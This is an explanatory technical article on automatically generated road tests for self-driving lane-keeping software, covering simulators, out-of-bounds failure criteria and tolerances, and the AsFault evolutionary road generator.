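# Automatically generated road tests for self-driving cars and the out-of-bounds failure criterion

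## What is a generated road test, and why are self-driving cars tested this way?

In a generated road test, a computer program creates the shape of a road, and the driving software being tested drives along it from start to end in a simulator. The software's task is lane keeping, which means steering, and often choosing the speed, so that the car stays inside its lane. If the car leaves the lane by more than the test allows, it is out of bounds (OOB) and the software fails the test.

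Software engineers have tested driving software this way since about 2018. The best-known early generator is AsFault, which Gambi, Müller and Fraser published in 2019. Yearly competitions between generators began in 2021, and a large public dataset, SensoDat, followed in 2024. In *ICST Tool Competition 2025*, Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues (2025) counted 32,580 tests in SensoDat, all with recorded results.

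Lane keeping is only one part of driving, but it gets attention because it is important for safety and easy to test under controlled conditions, according to Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues (2026) in *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics*. *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 86.3% of model-year 2023 vehicles in the US have a lane-keeping assistant, and that about 37% of US crashes involve a lane departure.

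### One test from start to end

The input to each test is an ordered list of points on a flat map. For example, the five points (20, 50), (70, 50), (110, 70), (120, 110) and (120, 160), in metres, describe a road that runs east, bends left and ends heading north. Usually, only the points change from one test to the next.

A test framework, the program between the generator and the simulator, joins the points with a cubic spline. This is a chain of third-degree polynomials, one for each gap between neighbouring points, whose slope and curvature match where two pieces meet. Straight lines would leave a kink at each point, and no car can follow a kink. The framework then lays a lane on either side of the curve. In frenetic-lib's *Source code for freneticlib.executors.beamng.beamng_executor*, part of an open-source library for building such generators, the road stays at a constant height and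 is 8 m wide, which leaves about 4 m for each of two lanes.

The road must then pass a validity check. Under the rules that Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues (2023) give in *SBFT Tool Competition 2023*, a valid road does not cross itself, has no overly sharp turns and fits inside a map of fixed size, which was 200 m by 200 m in that contest. Without the rule on sharp turns, a generator could win by drawing hairpins that no driver could manage. *SWAT tool at SBST*, a report on an entry to the 2021 competition, gives the original form of this rule, which is that the car must be able to fit completely inside the lane while it drives the turn. Some generators waste much of their effort on invalid roads, which made up nearly half of one entrant's roads in 2023 and none of another's.

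The frenetic-lib module *Source code for freneticlib.executors.road_validator*, which its developers adapted from the competition's own check, requires a road to have between 2 and 499 points and be at least 20 m long. To measure sharpness, it fits circles through nearby points and takes the smallest radius. It then multiplies that radius by 3.28 to convert metres to feet and compares the result with a threshold of 47. The tightest permitted bend therefore has a radius of about 14.3 m, not 47 m.

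If the road passes, the framework builds it in the simulator, puts the car at the first point and hands control to the test subject, with the last point as the target. When the drive ends, the framework applies an oracle, which is the software testing term for the rule that decides whether a test passed or failed. Unlike a sorting program, which has only one correct output, a drive has no single correct trajectory, so testers need a criterion that many different good drives would satisfy. In this field they mostly use "the car did not go out of bounds". The framework measures what share of the car lies outside the lane and compares it with a threshold, which differs from study to study.

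### The simulator and the two usual drivers

Most of this work runs on BeamNG.tech, a driving simulator that grew out of a video game and was formerly called BeamNG.research. It is a soft-body simulator, which means it treats a vehicle as a structure that can bend and break, while most driving simulators treat it as a few rigid blocks. In *Soft-body Simulation and Procedural Generation*, Maul, Mueller and colleagues describe one car model with 714 nodes, which are points with mass, and 4,479 beams connecting them. Each beam acts as a damped spring with force $F = -kx - c\dot{x}$, where $x$ is how far the beam is stretched or compressed, $k$ is its stiffness and $c$ is its internal friction. The program recomputes these forces up to 2,000 times a second. Together they produce the behaviour of the whole car, such as the way its weight shifts in a bend, so this behaviour doesn't have to be programmed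 separately. Four of the paper's six authors worked for the company that makes the simulator, so they had a commercial interest in arguing that it is accurate, but the method itself is well suited to simulating a car close to the limit of its grip.

Two test subjects recur in study after study, and they differ most in the information they have about the road.

BeamNG.AI, the driver that ships with the simulator, has the exact geometry of the whole road before the car moves. *Does Road Diversity Really Matter in Testing Automated Driving Systems?* (2022) describes its planned trajectory as a compromise between maximising speed within a set limit and keeping the car in the right lane as far as possible. A setting named "aggression" shifts the balance. In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection* (2021), Khatiri, Birchler and colleagues found that on randomly generated roads, BeamNG.AI left the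 lane in 26% of tests at a cautious setting, 45% at a moderate one and 96% at a reckless one. They also ran Driver.AI, a more careful planner that comes with AsFault, on the roads they had used for the moderate setting, and it failed on 19% of them. A failure rate therefore means very little unless it is reported with the roads, driver and settings that produced it.

DAVE-2 is a neural network design from NVIDIA that steers without a map. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*. They recorded about 72 hours of human driving and trained a network of about 250,000 parameters, small by present standards, to turn one image from a front-facing camera into one steering command. They expressed the command as $1/r$, where $r$ is the turning radius, because $r$ becomes infinite on a straight road. Researchers call this kind of training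 behavioural cloning. The training procedure adjusts the network to reduce the mean squared error between its steering commands and those of the expert driver (*Two is Better Than One*, 2023).

In the testing literature, "DAVE-2" refers to a design, and research groups train their own copies. Biagiola and colleagues trained theirs entirely inside BeamNG.tech to imitate an expert driver, BeamNG.AI, which a script kept in the centre of the lane. The architecture may also vary. The NVIDIA network had five convolutional layers, which pick out image features, and three fully connected layers, while the competition report describes three convolutional and five fully connected layers. Either the numbers in the report are swapped or the network was different.

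### Why the shape of a road is enough

It may seem odd that an empty road in good weather could make a car fail. For a driver that has the road geometry in advance, the difficulty is grip. A car of mass $m$ in a bend of radius $r$ at speed $v$ needs a sideways force of $mv^2/r$. On a flat road only the tyres can supply it, and they can supply at most $\mu m g$, where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road and $g$ is 9.81 m/s². Setting the two equal, the mass cancels and the highest possible speed is

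$$v = \sqrt{\mu g r}$$

With a friction coefficient of 0.8, a plausible value for dry asphalt, a car can take a bend of 20 m radius at up to 12.5 m/s, or about 45 km/h. To take a bend at 70 km/h, it needs a radius of about 48 m. Driver.AI applies this formula to every turn to set its speed. Road engineers also use a version of it. *Evaluation of Safety in Horizontal Curves of Roads* (Abdollahzadeh Nasiri, Rahmani and colleagues, 2020) gives the minimum radius as $R = V^2/(127(e+f))$, where $V$ is the speed in km/h, $e$ is the banking of the road and $f$ is the sideways friction. For a flat road, this gives the same 48 m. The paper also notes that the formula ignores factors such as the vehicle's weight and size and any slope along the road.

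The tightest bend the validity rule permits has a radius of 14.3 m, and a car can take it at no more than about 38 km/h without sliding. In the 2023 competition, BeamNG.AI drove with a speed limit of 70 km/h. A generator could therefore produce valid roads on which BeamNG.AI had to lose almost half its speed at the right place or slide out.

Lack of grip cannot explain DAVE-2's failures in the same contest. Its speed limit was 25 km/h, and at that speed a friction coefficient of 0.8 would carry a car round a bend of about 6 m radius, far tighter than the validity check allows. The winning generator still found about six failures in each three-hour run, under a stricter threshold than the one for BeamNG.AI. For a camera-driven network, a bend changes the image. The lane markings swing to one side, less of the road ahead is visible, and the correct steering angle is larger than the small angles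 that dominate ordinary driving. A slightly wrong command then puts the car off-centre, so the next image differs a little more from the training images, and the error can grow.

Bojarski and colleagues used a higher proportion of curve images to counter a bias towards driving straight. A network trained only on good driving would let the car "slowly drift off the road", so they also added artificially shifted and rotated images, each with a steering command that would bring the car back within two seconds. Biagiola and colleagues trained their DAVE-2 on good driving only and mention no shifted images. Some of its failures may come from that choice, and a better training set might remove them.

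Production cars with lane-keeping assistance can drift out of their lane in a bend at speeds well below the limit of grip. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles*, drove two such cars into an empty bend of 250 m radius on a closed track. Both stayed in the lane at 60 km/h, one drifted out at 90 km/h, and both did at 120 km/h. By the formula above, a car could take a flat, dry bend of that radius at almost 160 km/h without losing grip. Wang and colleagues, who studied recorded drives of production cars on public roads, suspect that built-in limits on steering torque, or on how fast the steering angle may change, stop the assistant from turning the wheel quickly enough. According to *LaWanle* (2026), newer, leading driving models still fail at simple turns in simulation, and in different ways. On one benchmark, UniAD was cutting the corner in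 81% of its first departures from the road or collisions, while Alpamayo 1.5 ended up on the outside of the turn in 94% of its own.

### How a program looks for difficult roads

The word "generated" comes from procedural content generation, a games-industry technique in which an algorithm produces levels, landscapes or roads that a designer would otherwise draw by hand. The simplest generator strings random bends together. This is enough to make a reckless driver fail, as the 96% failure rate shows, but a careful driver completes most random roads without incident, so most of those simulations are wasted.

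Search-based testing treats finding a failure as an optimisation problem. Each candidate road gets a fitness score, and the search looks for roads with higher scores. In *Automatic Generation of Challenging Road Networks for ALKS Testing* (2021), the fitness function depends on how the car performed with respect to crossing the centre line or leaving the road. A graded score is more informative than pass or fail. If the car stayed inside the lane on two roads but came within a few centimetres of the edge on one of them, that road is the better starting point for the next attempt. In that study, every run of the search produced at least one failing road.

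The usual search method is a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates, recombines and alters them, and repeats. *Diversity-guided Search Exploration for Self-driving Cars Test Generation through Frenet Space Encoding* (2024) describes one that stores a road as 50 curvature values, one for each stretch. Crossover cuts two roads at a random position and exchanges the pieces. A swap trades two stretches within the same road. Mutation picks a random position and overwrites the values around it with a random curvature, which puts a new bend into the road. These operations use no knowledge of driving, so only the fitness function guides the search. When fitness depends on how the car drove, each new candidate requires another simulated drive.

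### Why simulate, and what the simulation leaves out

Generated tests can cover many more roads than physical tests. Li and colleagues needed a closed test site, instrumented cars and trained drivers to test six combinations of radius and speed, with three repetitions each. The winning generator of the 2023 competition, running on a desktop computer, produced about 278 roads in three hours to test BeamNG.AI, or one every 39 seconds. Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues consider it infeasible to show safety by physical driving alone because it would take millions of kilometres.

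Danger is another reason to test in simulation. Li and colleagues could let their cars drift out of the lane because the track was closed, but doing the same on a mountain road would be too dangerous. Maul and colleagues add that physical tests are hard to repeat because light, weather and surface change between drives, whereas in simulation these conditions can be kept the same. The result of a simulated drive may still vary for reasons internal to the simulator. Birchler and colleagues name cost as simulation's greatest limiting factor, because the runs are long and often need expensive hardware.

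The drawback of all this control is that the test world is very plain. Biagiola and colleagues fixed the conditions as a sunny day and a flat two-lane road with grass on both sides. There is no other traffic and there are no pedestrians. Most versions also lack junctions and roundabouts, since the competition rules require one continuous road that never meets itself. In 2025 Birchler and colleagues still listed obstacles and weather as additions for future years. In a bachelor's thesis at the University of Udine, Fabris found that the outcome of some tests changed when elevation was added to the roads.

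Wang and colleagues found that the dominant factors associated with lane-keeping failures in production cars were sharp curves, faded lane markings, and low contrast between the markings and the pavement. Varying only the shape of the road cannot test how a car handles faded or low-contrast markings.

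## When does a car count as having left its lane?

A car can leave its lane by a few centimetres or by its whole width, for an instant or for the rest of the drive. To decide whether the car has failed the test, a tester has to choose which part of the car to track, how far out it may go, how often to check, and whether the oncoming lane counts as outside. Researchers have made these choices differently, so the same drive can pass in one study and fail in another.

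### The car as a single point

Müller's master's thesis, *Evolutionary Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), set out a definition step by step. It appeared a year before AsFault, which Müller co-wrote. During each drive, a script read the car's position from the simulator every 250 milliseconds. The simulator did not supply the car's outline, so Müller represented the car by one point, the centre of the rear axle. The trace $(p_1, p_2, \dots, p_n)$ is the list of these points in time order.

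Each lane is a polygon between a left and a right edge. A car is in its lane while the point representing its position lies inside that lane's polygon, and out of bounds otherwise. Müller counts the oncoming lane as outside because driving into oncoming traffic is a particularly dangerous result of poor lane keeping.

A car that stays outside for two seconds leaves about eight outside points in the trace, but it has made only one mistake. Müller therefore groups consecutive outside points into an out-of-bounds episode (OBE) and counts episodes. In symbols, an episode is a run of points

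$$(p_i, \dots, p_j), \quad i < j, \quad \text{with } p_k \text{ outside the lane for every } i \le k \le j,$$

where the points just before and just after the run, if there are any, lie inside.

The thesis's formulas do not quite match its prose. Its formula for being in the lane accepts a point in any lane of any road, which would include the oncoming lane. Its formula for an episode omits the condition that the points just before and after the episode are inside the lane. So five outside readings in a row contain ten runs of two or more points that fit the formula, and only the prose makes clear that they form a single episode. Because $i$ must be smaller than $j$, a single outside reading between two inside ones does not count as an episode. Someone who rebuilt the criterion from the formulas alone could get quite different counts from someone who followed the prose.

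Müller notes that using a single point can only help the driver, because part of the car may hang over the edge without being counted. Using the rear axle helps a little more when the car leaves the lane nose first. If the axles are 2.7 m apart, the rear one is about 1.35 m behind the middle of the car. When the car is at 10 degrees to the lane, the centre of that axle is therefore 23 cm further in than the middle.

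### The share of the car outside

The yearly competitions measure how much of the car's area is outside the lane instead of tracking a single point. *Machine Learning Testing in an ADAS Case Study* (Moghadam, Borg and colleagues, 2022) describes the rule from the 2021 contest. The framework encloses the car in a rectangle, its bounding box, and records a failure when the share of that rectangle outside the lane exceeds a threshold called the OOB tolerance. A higher tolerance is more lenient. Biagiola and colleagues explain that at a tolerance of 0.5, the test fails when at least half of the car is outside.

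A short calculation converts the tolerance into a distance. Take a car of width $w$ driving parallel to the edge of a lane of width $L$, with its centre at a distance $d$ from the centre of the lane. This distance is the car's lateral position. The car's outer side is $d + w/2$ from the centre of the lane, so a strip of width $d + w/2 - L/2$ lies outside. Dividing by $w$ gives the share of the car that is outside. If we set that share equal to the tolerance $\tau$ and solve for $d$, we get the lateral position at which the test fails:

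$$d = \frac{L}{2} + w\left(\tau - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

For a car 1.8 m wide in a 4 m lane, the side of the car reaches the edge at a lateral position of 1.10 m. The test fails later than that:

| OOB tolerance | Where it applies | Lateral position at failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | DAVE-2 at up to 25 km/h, competitions of 2023 and 2024 | 1.28 m |
| 0.50 | Example given by Biagiola and colleagues | 2.00 m |
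| 0.85 | BeamNG.AI at up to 70 km/h, competitions of 2021, 2023 and 2024 | 2.63 m |
| 0.95 | BeamNG.AI without a speed limit, competition of 2021; default setting in frenetic-lib | 2.81 m |

Müller's point rule corresponds to 2.00 m for the same car, because the centre of the rear axle crosses the edge when half of the car has crossed it.

The car's angle to the lane changes these distances very little. Turning a 4.5 m long car by 10 degrees moves the failure positions for tolerances of 0.10 and 0.85 by about 3 cm at most. The one for 0.50 doesn't move, because any straight line through the middle of a rectangle cuts it in half. Lane width matters much more. In a 3 m lane, every distance in the table would be 50 cm shorter. The competition reports of 2023 and 2024 give the tolerance without the lane width, so a reader can't work out from them how far the car had to stray.

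A tolerance of 0.85 allows a car to go very far over the middle of the road. Just before the test fails, the car in the example has 1.53 m of its 1.8 m width in the oncoming lane, so its far side is 3.53 m from the centre of its own lane. The near side of an identical car in the centre of the oncoming lane would be 3.10 m from the same point. The two cars would overlap by 43 cm and collide head-on while the lane-keeping test still counted as passed.

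The area rule also treats both sides of the lane alike, so a plain count of failures does not distinguish a car that entered the opposite lane from one that ran onto the grass. Moghadam and colleagues write that most generators have difficulty making the car enter the opposite lane, but that two of their own search methods succeeded.

Biagiola and colleagues write that they set a stricter tolerance for DAVE-2 to trigger failures in the slower driver. *SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Biagiola and Klikovits, 2024) kept both settings, so the two drivers' failure counts do not show which one keeps its lane better. In 2023, the winning generator found about 43 failing roads per run for BeamNG.AI and 6 for DAVE-2. A car with 85% of its area outside the lane must have had 10% outside a moment earlier, so applying DAVE-2's 10% tolerance to BeamNG.AI's drives could only have added failures. But BeamNG.AI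 was also allowed to drive almost three times as fast, so its higher count may reflect its speed, the quality of its driving, or both.

Moghadam and colleagues describe BeamNG.AI as a neural network that steers from camera images. This is probably wrong, because Biagiola and Klikovits call it rule-based, and Müller, who had interviewed its developer, describes it as a planner.

### What happens between two readings

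A verdict can only use the positions that the script records, so it misses any case where the car leaves the lane and returns between two readings. In 250 ms, a car covers 4.9 m at 70 km/h, which is more than the length of most cars, and 1.7 m at 25 km/h.

Müller's two-point minimum widens the gap. An excursion shorter than 250 ms can produce at most one outside reading, so it never counts. One that lasts between 250 and 500 ms counts only if two readings happen to fall within it. Only an excursion of 500 ms or more is certain to count, and a car at 70 km/h travels 9.7 m in 500 ms.

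Excursions this short are also shallow. Suppose that a car on a straight road drifts over the edge and steers back with a constant sideways acceleration $a$. If it is outside for a time $T$, it gets no further past the edge than

$$h = \frac{aT^2}{8}$$

With a friction coefficient of 0.8, tyres allow a sideways acceleration of about 7.8 m/s². An excursion can then reach a depth of at most roughly 6 cm if it lasts 250 ms, or 25 cm if it lasts 500 ms. These errors are small compared with the 1.35 m between tolerances of 0.10 and 0.85. Sampling at this rate can miss a car that slightly crosses the edge, but it will detect one that drives far onto the grass.

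Episode counts are more sensitive to how often the script records the car's position. If a car weaves along the edge and returns to the lane for less than 250 ms, the script may record only points outside the lane and count two episodes as one. The competition reports do not give their framework's recording interval, so the size of this effect in their results is unknown.

### Several scores for one drive

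A tester can reduce the same trace to a score in several ways. The competitions use pass or fail for each road, and Müller counts episodes. Other options are the greatest distance from the centre of the lane and the total time outside. These scores can rank two drives in opposite orders. Suppose that in drive A the car slides wide in one bend and takes eight seconds to get back, while in drive B it drifts slightly over the edge in three bends, for 0.6 seconds each time. Drive B is worse by number of episodes, but drive A is worse by total time outside.

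| Score | Drive A | Drive B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, point rule | fail | fail |
| Number of episodes | 1 | 3 |
| Total time outside | 8 s | 1.8 s |
| Greatest distance from lane centre | 4.5 m | 2.2 m |
| Pass or fail, OOB tolerance 0.85 | fail | pass |

Drive B has three times as many episodes as drive A, but it does as well or better on every other measure in the table. It has no failures under the usual competition setting for BeamNG.AI.

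This problem occurred in Müller's experiments, in which BeamNG.AI drove sets of 25 roads at a careful and a reckless setting. Müller repeated each experiment seven times. On randomly generated roads, with the best of 50 sets kept each time, the careful driver averaged 28.4 out-of-bounds episodes and the reckless one 25.0. On roads evolved by a genetic algorithm, the averages were 47.0 and 44.3. According to Müller, the reckless driver went further out and stayed out longer while still heading for the goal, so it had fewer chances to leave the lane again.

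The difference on the evolved roads is small compared with the variation between runs (standard deviations of 6.5 and 10.3). The difference on the random roads is more convincing (1.5 and 2.5). Even equal counts would be a poor result for a measure of lane keeping. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection* (2021) reports that BeamNG.AI's failure rate rose steeply as its setting became more reckless, though it used different roads and counted failing roads instead of episodes.

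The competition reports use "OOBs" for the number of roads that caused a failure, while Müller's OBE count can include several episodes from one road. The 47 episodes from Müller's 25 evolved roads are therefore not directly comparable with the 43 failures from about 278 roads in the 2023 competition.

A pass-or-fail result avoids the problem of the reckless driver, but it discards almost all other information about the drive. A car one centimetre over the threshold gets the same result as a car that has left the road completely. A car that never moves would pass, because it never leaves its lane. In Müller's early trials the car sometimes failed to start, so Müller added a time limit of one second per metre of road and recorded a separate failure when the car exceeded it.

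Search methods usually target the car's greatest distance from the lane centre, because this measure also ranks roads on which the car stayed in its lane. Müller chose the maximum rather than the average because a car spends most of a drive well inside its lane, and an average would smooth out the few dangerous moments. Moghadam and colleagues use half the lane width minus this distance, which falls below zero once the car's reference point has crossed the lane edge. The maximum does not reflect how long the car was out of its lane, so half a second outside can give the same value as eight seconds.

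The trace can also help explain a failure. Müller lists the car's speed when it left the lane, the type of road segment, and the time the car needed to recover. If a car leaves its lane only in left turns, for instance, an engineer can start by looking at how it handles them.

### Lane departure in other tests

Other studies measure lane keeping in ways that would change many of these verdicts. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) uses cross-track error, the distance between the car and the line it should follow. The study tested a 1:16 scale car and its simulated twin on a two-lane road, where the car followed the middle line as if the whole road were one lane. In the simulator's units, the road's borders are at −2 and +2, and the car counts as off-road when it is more than 2.22 from the middle. The car may therefore use the full width of the road, half of which would be the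 oncoming lane under Müller's rule.

The physical car had no sensor for its lateral position, so Stocco and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate it from camera images. Whether the car counts as having left its lane therefore depends on the error in that estimate as well as on the chosen threshold.

NAVSIM-v2, a current benchmark for driving models, has a lane-keeping score that depends on both distance and time. The benchmark evaluates four-second planned drives in scenes recorded from real traffic. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a counter that goes up by one at each reading where the car is more than 0.5 m from the centreline of its route. The counter returns to zero when the car comes closer, and keeps its value while the car is in an intersection. If it reaches the equivalent of two seconds, the plan fails. *CodeWAM* (2026), which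 presents a new driving model, gives the same default limits.

The 1.8 m wide car in the earlier example still has 0.6 m between its side and the edge of the lane when it is 0.5 m from the centreline. The NAVSIM-v2 rule therefore measures how well a car stays centred, and a car can fail it without touching a lane marking. A car could also move two metres from the centreline for 1.9 seconds and keep a perfect lane-keeping score.

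Other parts of the benchmark cover some of those cases. One check compares the car's whole outline with the drivable area. Another measures how far the car travels in an oncoming lane within one second, outside intersections. The car gets the full score for this check if it travels less than 2 m, half for 2 m to just under 6 m, and zero for 6 m or more. At 70 km/h, a car covers 6 m in about 0.3 seconds.

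The first version of NAVSIM gave driving direction no weight in the total score. To test the effect, Zhu and colleagues built 42 pairs of trajectories that matched in progress, comfort and the other scored properties. One trajectory in each pair followed the route, and the other travelled against traffic for 8.8 m on average. The mean scores of the two groups differed by 0.00002. Müller's formula, applied literally, would also leave wrong-way driving unpenalized, because it accepts a point in any lane.

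Zhu and colleagues also show why thresholds are a problem once developers optimise for a score. Driving can get worse without lowering the score, as long as it stays on the passing side of the threshold. They recommend publishing the continuous measurements next to the thresholded score. For generated road tests, this would mean publishing the car's lateral position over the whole drive along with the verdict. A reader could then apply any tolerance, provided the data also included the car's size and heading and the lane's width.

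The rules for production cars are stricter than most of the competition settings. UN Regulation 157, which the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted in 2020 for automated lane keeping systems, forbids the car to cross any lane marking, measured from the outer edge of the front tyre to the outer edge of the marking. For the car in the example, that means a lateral position of roughly 1.1 to 1.3 m, depending on the width of the marking and on where the 4 m lane ends. In the lane-support tests that Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, ran in the early 2020s, the car drifted gently towards a line. The lane-keeping system had to keep it from going more than 0.3 m past the inner edge of the marking, which corresponds to about 1.40 m. Both limits are close to the 1.28 m that follows from an OOB tolerance of 0.10, and far from the 2.63 m for a tolerance of 0.85.

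UN Regulation 79 covers steering systems, including lane-keeping assistance that a human driver supervises. It also forbids crossing a lane marking, but only while the sideways acceleration stays below a maximum that the manufacturer specifies. The out-of-bounds criterion applies at any sideways acceleration, so a car that slides out of a bend at the limit of its grip fails a generated road test but doesn't necessarily break the regulation.

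## How did AsFault by Gambi, Müller and Fraser evolve difficult roads, and what did it find?

AsFault assembles roads from simple pieces, runs a driver on them in the simulator, and breeds new roads from the ones on which the car strayed furthest from the centre of its lane. It grew out of Müller's thesis, which Gambi advised. The thesis describes the method and four experiments, all with BeamNG.AI as the driver. Two papers followed in 2019, and one added a second driver.

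### Drawing a random road

An AsFault road is a chain of segments, each a straight, a left turn or a right turn. To make a segment, the program starts with a line across the road that has a point at every lane edge, and places a copy of it where the segment should end. For a straight, it moves the copy forward by up to 300 m. For a turn, it rotates the copy by up to 120 degrees around a pivot 1 to 50 m to the side. It then adds lines in between and connects the matching points to form the lane edges.

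Turns at the lower limit are extremely tight. If the lanes are 4 m wide and the pivot is 1 m from the edge of the road, the middle of the inner lane has a radius of 3 m. An ordinary car can't steer that sharply, so the driver has to swing wide and cut the corner. Unlike the later competitions, the thesis has no rule against overly sharp turns, and it doesn't report how many its roads contained.

A road starts at a random point on the edge of a square map, with a straight that points towards the middle. The program adds random segments, each beginning where the last one ended, until the road leaves the map. A random road easily runs into itself. Müller's first version checked for this only when the road was complete and threw the whole road away if it crossed itself, which made generation very slow. The next version checked after every segment. If a segment crossed the road, the program removed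 it and tried another, backtracking further if nothing fitted. Roads could still wind into a corner that took a long time to get out of, so Müller added a target point on the opposite side of the map and rejected any segment that took the road further away from it.

Random AsFault roads therefore run fairly directly across the map. The thesis contains no such rule for evolved roads, which only have to be valid, so they can take detours and become longer.

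### Road networks and the choice of a route

A test can also use several roads that cross one another. Where two roads cross, their centre lines must meet at exactly one point, and neither crossing segment may start or end on top of another segment. Otherwise, one road could overlap the side of another and leave a patch of tarmac that is neither a junction nor a lane. The car must also be able to reach every road in the network from every other road.

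A network offers many routes, so the program picks one for the car to follow. It builds a graph with the segments as nodes and an edge wherever a car can drive directly from one segment to another. It then chooses random pairs of segments at the map's boundary, samples routes between them that use no segment twice, and keeps the longest. It samples routes instead of listing them all because the number of possible routes can grow factorially with the number of segments.

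Müller fixed the route in advance so that AsFault could measure how far the car was from where it should be. As a result, AsFault cannot test how driving software chooses its own route. Software that handles sharp turns badly might sensibly avoid them, but in AsFault it must follow the fixed route.

### Breeding harder roads

AsFault works on a suite of 25 tests at a time. The first suite is random. The program simulates each test, gives it a fitness score and uses the results to create a new suite, called the next generation. Müller ran most experiments for 50 generations, or about 1,250 simulated drives.

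The program selects parents by tournament, drawing a few tests at random and taking the one with the highest fitness. Tests with high fitness usually win, but a weaker test can still become a parent if the others drawn are even weaker, which keeps some variety in the suite. The program also copies the best test of each generation unchanged into the next.

Two parents can exchange material in two ways. The "join" operator works on single roads. Suppose that road A consists of a long straight, a left turn, a short straight and a right turn, and that road B consists of a short straight, a right turn, a sharp left turn and a long straight. The program cuts each road at a random place, say A after two segments and B after one, and swaps the ends:

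| Road | Segments |
|---|---|
| First child | long straight, left turn (from A), right turn, sharp left turn, long straight (from B) |
| Second child | short straight (from B), short straight, right turn (from A) |

The program then moves and rotates each borrowed end to fit its new beginning. The first child has a left turn followed directly by a right turn, which neither parent had. It also has five segments, while each parent had four, so joining can lengthen a road as well as rearrange it.

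The "merge" operator works on networks. One child gets a random selection of whole roads from each parent, and the other child gets the remaining roads. If a parent has only one road, one of the children may be empty, and the program rejects an empty child.

Mutation replaces one random segment with a newly generated one, and the program shifts the segments after it to fit. Müller set the mutation rate to 50%, so about half the offspring were also mutated.

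All of these operations can easily produce an invalid road. A borrowed end may cross the new beginning, or stop before it reaches the edge of the map. The program tries again after a failure, but becomes more likely to give up each time. If it runs out of pairs before it has 25 valid offspring, it fills the remaining places with the fittest tests of the previous generation. Müller doesn't report how often this happened. If it was common, the suite would have filled up with old roads and their close relatives, which may partly explain why evolved suites were so uniform.

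### Why the fitness is a distance

The score that drives all this is the car's greatest distance from the centre of its lane. For a test with the trace $(p_1, \dots, p_n)$ and the prescribed route $P$, it is

$$\text{fitness} = \max_i \; \text{dist}(p_i, P)$$

where dist is the shortest distance from a point to the centre of the lane along the route.

If the score were only pass or fail, and a careful driver stayed in its lane on all 25 roads of the first generation, every tournament would be a draw and the program would choose parents at random. With the distance as the score, a sharp turn that made the car drift is more likely to reach the next generation, where it may follow a longer straight, so that the car enters it faster.

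Counting out-of-bounds episodes would have the same weakness at the start of a search, but Müller counts them in the evaluation at the end. The search therefore optimises a different quantity from the one used in the evaluation, and the two can rank the same roads in opposite orders.

The definition has other odd effects. Because it uses the shortest distance to any part of the route, a car that cuts across a hairpin scores low as soon as it nears the other side. In a network, a car that misses its turn at a junction keeps moving away from the route, so the test's fitness rises even if the car is driving well on the wrong road.

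### Evolved roads against random ones

In the first experiment, every test had a single road on a 2 km by 2 km map. BeamNG.AI's aggression setting defaults to 1, and Müller used 0.75 for a careful driver and 1.25 for a reckless one. For comparison, the program generated 50 random suites of 25 roads and kept the suite with the most episodes, so random generation got as many drives as the evolutionary search.

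Evolution increased the average number of episodes by about 65% for the careful driver, from 28.4 to 47, and by 77% for the reckless one, from 25 to 44.3. Müller compared the seven runs of each kind with a Mann-Whitney test, which uses only the ranks of the results. For both drivers the p-value was below 0.01, meaning that differences this large would occur less than 1% of the time if the two methods were equally good.

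The fitness function also encouraged the long, distant excursions that kept the reckless driver's count below the careful one's.

The car left the lane most often on sharp turns with a nearby pivot, which Müller defines as turns of at least 45 degrees around a pivot less than 25 m away. Sometimes it left the lane on a straight, after barely making it through the previous turn and then failing to hold its position. In those cases, the mistake happened one segment before the one recorded.

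The random baseline, which Müller calls "quite sophisticated", was weaker than it could have been because it could only keep or discard roads in suites of 25. A tester who simulates 1,250 random roads would more naturally keep the 25 individual roads with the most episodes. For a rough estimate of how much this could matter, suppose that the number of episodes per random road follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent chance events. For the best of 50 suites to have 28.4 episodes, the average suite must have about 19. The 25 most difficult of the 1,250 roads would then have around 85 episodes in total, far more than the 47 of the evolved suites.

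The comparison also put the evolutionary search at a disadvantage, because Müller scored its last generation against the random method's best of 50. According to the thesis, good tests often disappeared between generations, either because no tournament selected them or because crossover spoiled them. The 25 best roads from the entire search would have scored higher. Evolution did make the average road harder, with about 1.9 episodes per road against an estimated 0.75 for a typical random one. But the experiment doesn't show which method produces the better 25 roads for the same amount of simulation.

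Some of the increase may also come from the roads getting longer, not harder. A longer road gives the car more opportunities to make a large error, so a fitness function based on the maximum error favours it. The evolved roads could grow through joining and didn't have to keep heading for the far side of the map. Müller tracked seven quantities, from episode counts to generation time, but not road length.

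### Road networks and the cost of simulation

The second experiment allowed several roads per test. When the program crossed two parents, it merged networks half the time and joined roads otherwise. Müller ran this version five times with the careful driver. The final suites averaged 98.2 episodes, compared with 47 for single roads.

Junctions cause errors that can't happen on a single road. In preliminary tests, BeamNG.AI sometimes turned into the wrong lane at an intersection and had to back out. But the program also picked the longest route it found through each network, and Müller expected this to raise the number of failures. If the routes were twice as long as the single roads, the driver would have failed at about the same rate per kilometre on both. The thesis doesn't give the route lengths needed to calculate that rate.

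The way the count grew also suggests that length mattered. In these network experiments, it rose quickly for about 15 generations and then much more slowly. Müller attributes this to the search first expanding the networks until the map was full and only then refining them.

The third experiment included a map of 1 km by 1 km, a quarter of the area of the larger map. The average number of episodes in the final suite fell only from 98.2 to 74.2, while the time for a complete run fell from 20.2 hours to 11.2. The smaller map therefore produced 6.6 episodes per hour of computing, compared with 4.9 for the larger one. By this measure, small maps are better for a tester with limited computing time, although their suites covered only about half as many combinations of road segments.

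The method's main practical problem was its running time. In the first experiment, an average run took 34.2 hours, 33.1 of them in the simulator. The geometric calculations, including backtracking and failed crossovers, took little more than an hour. Müller used an ordinary desktop computer that could run four copies of the simulator at once. He calculated that 30 repeats of a single condition would have taken almost a month and a half.

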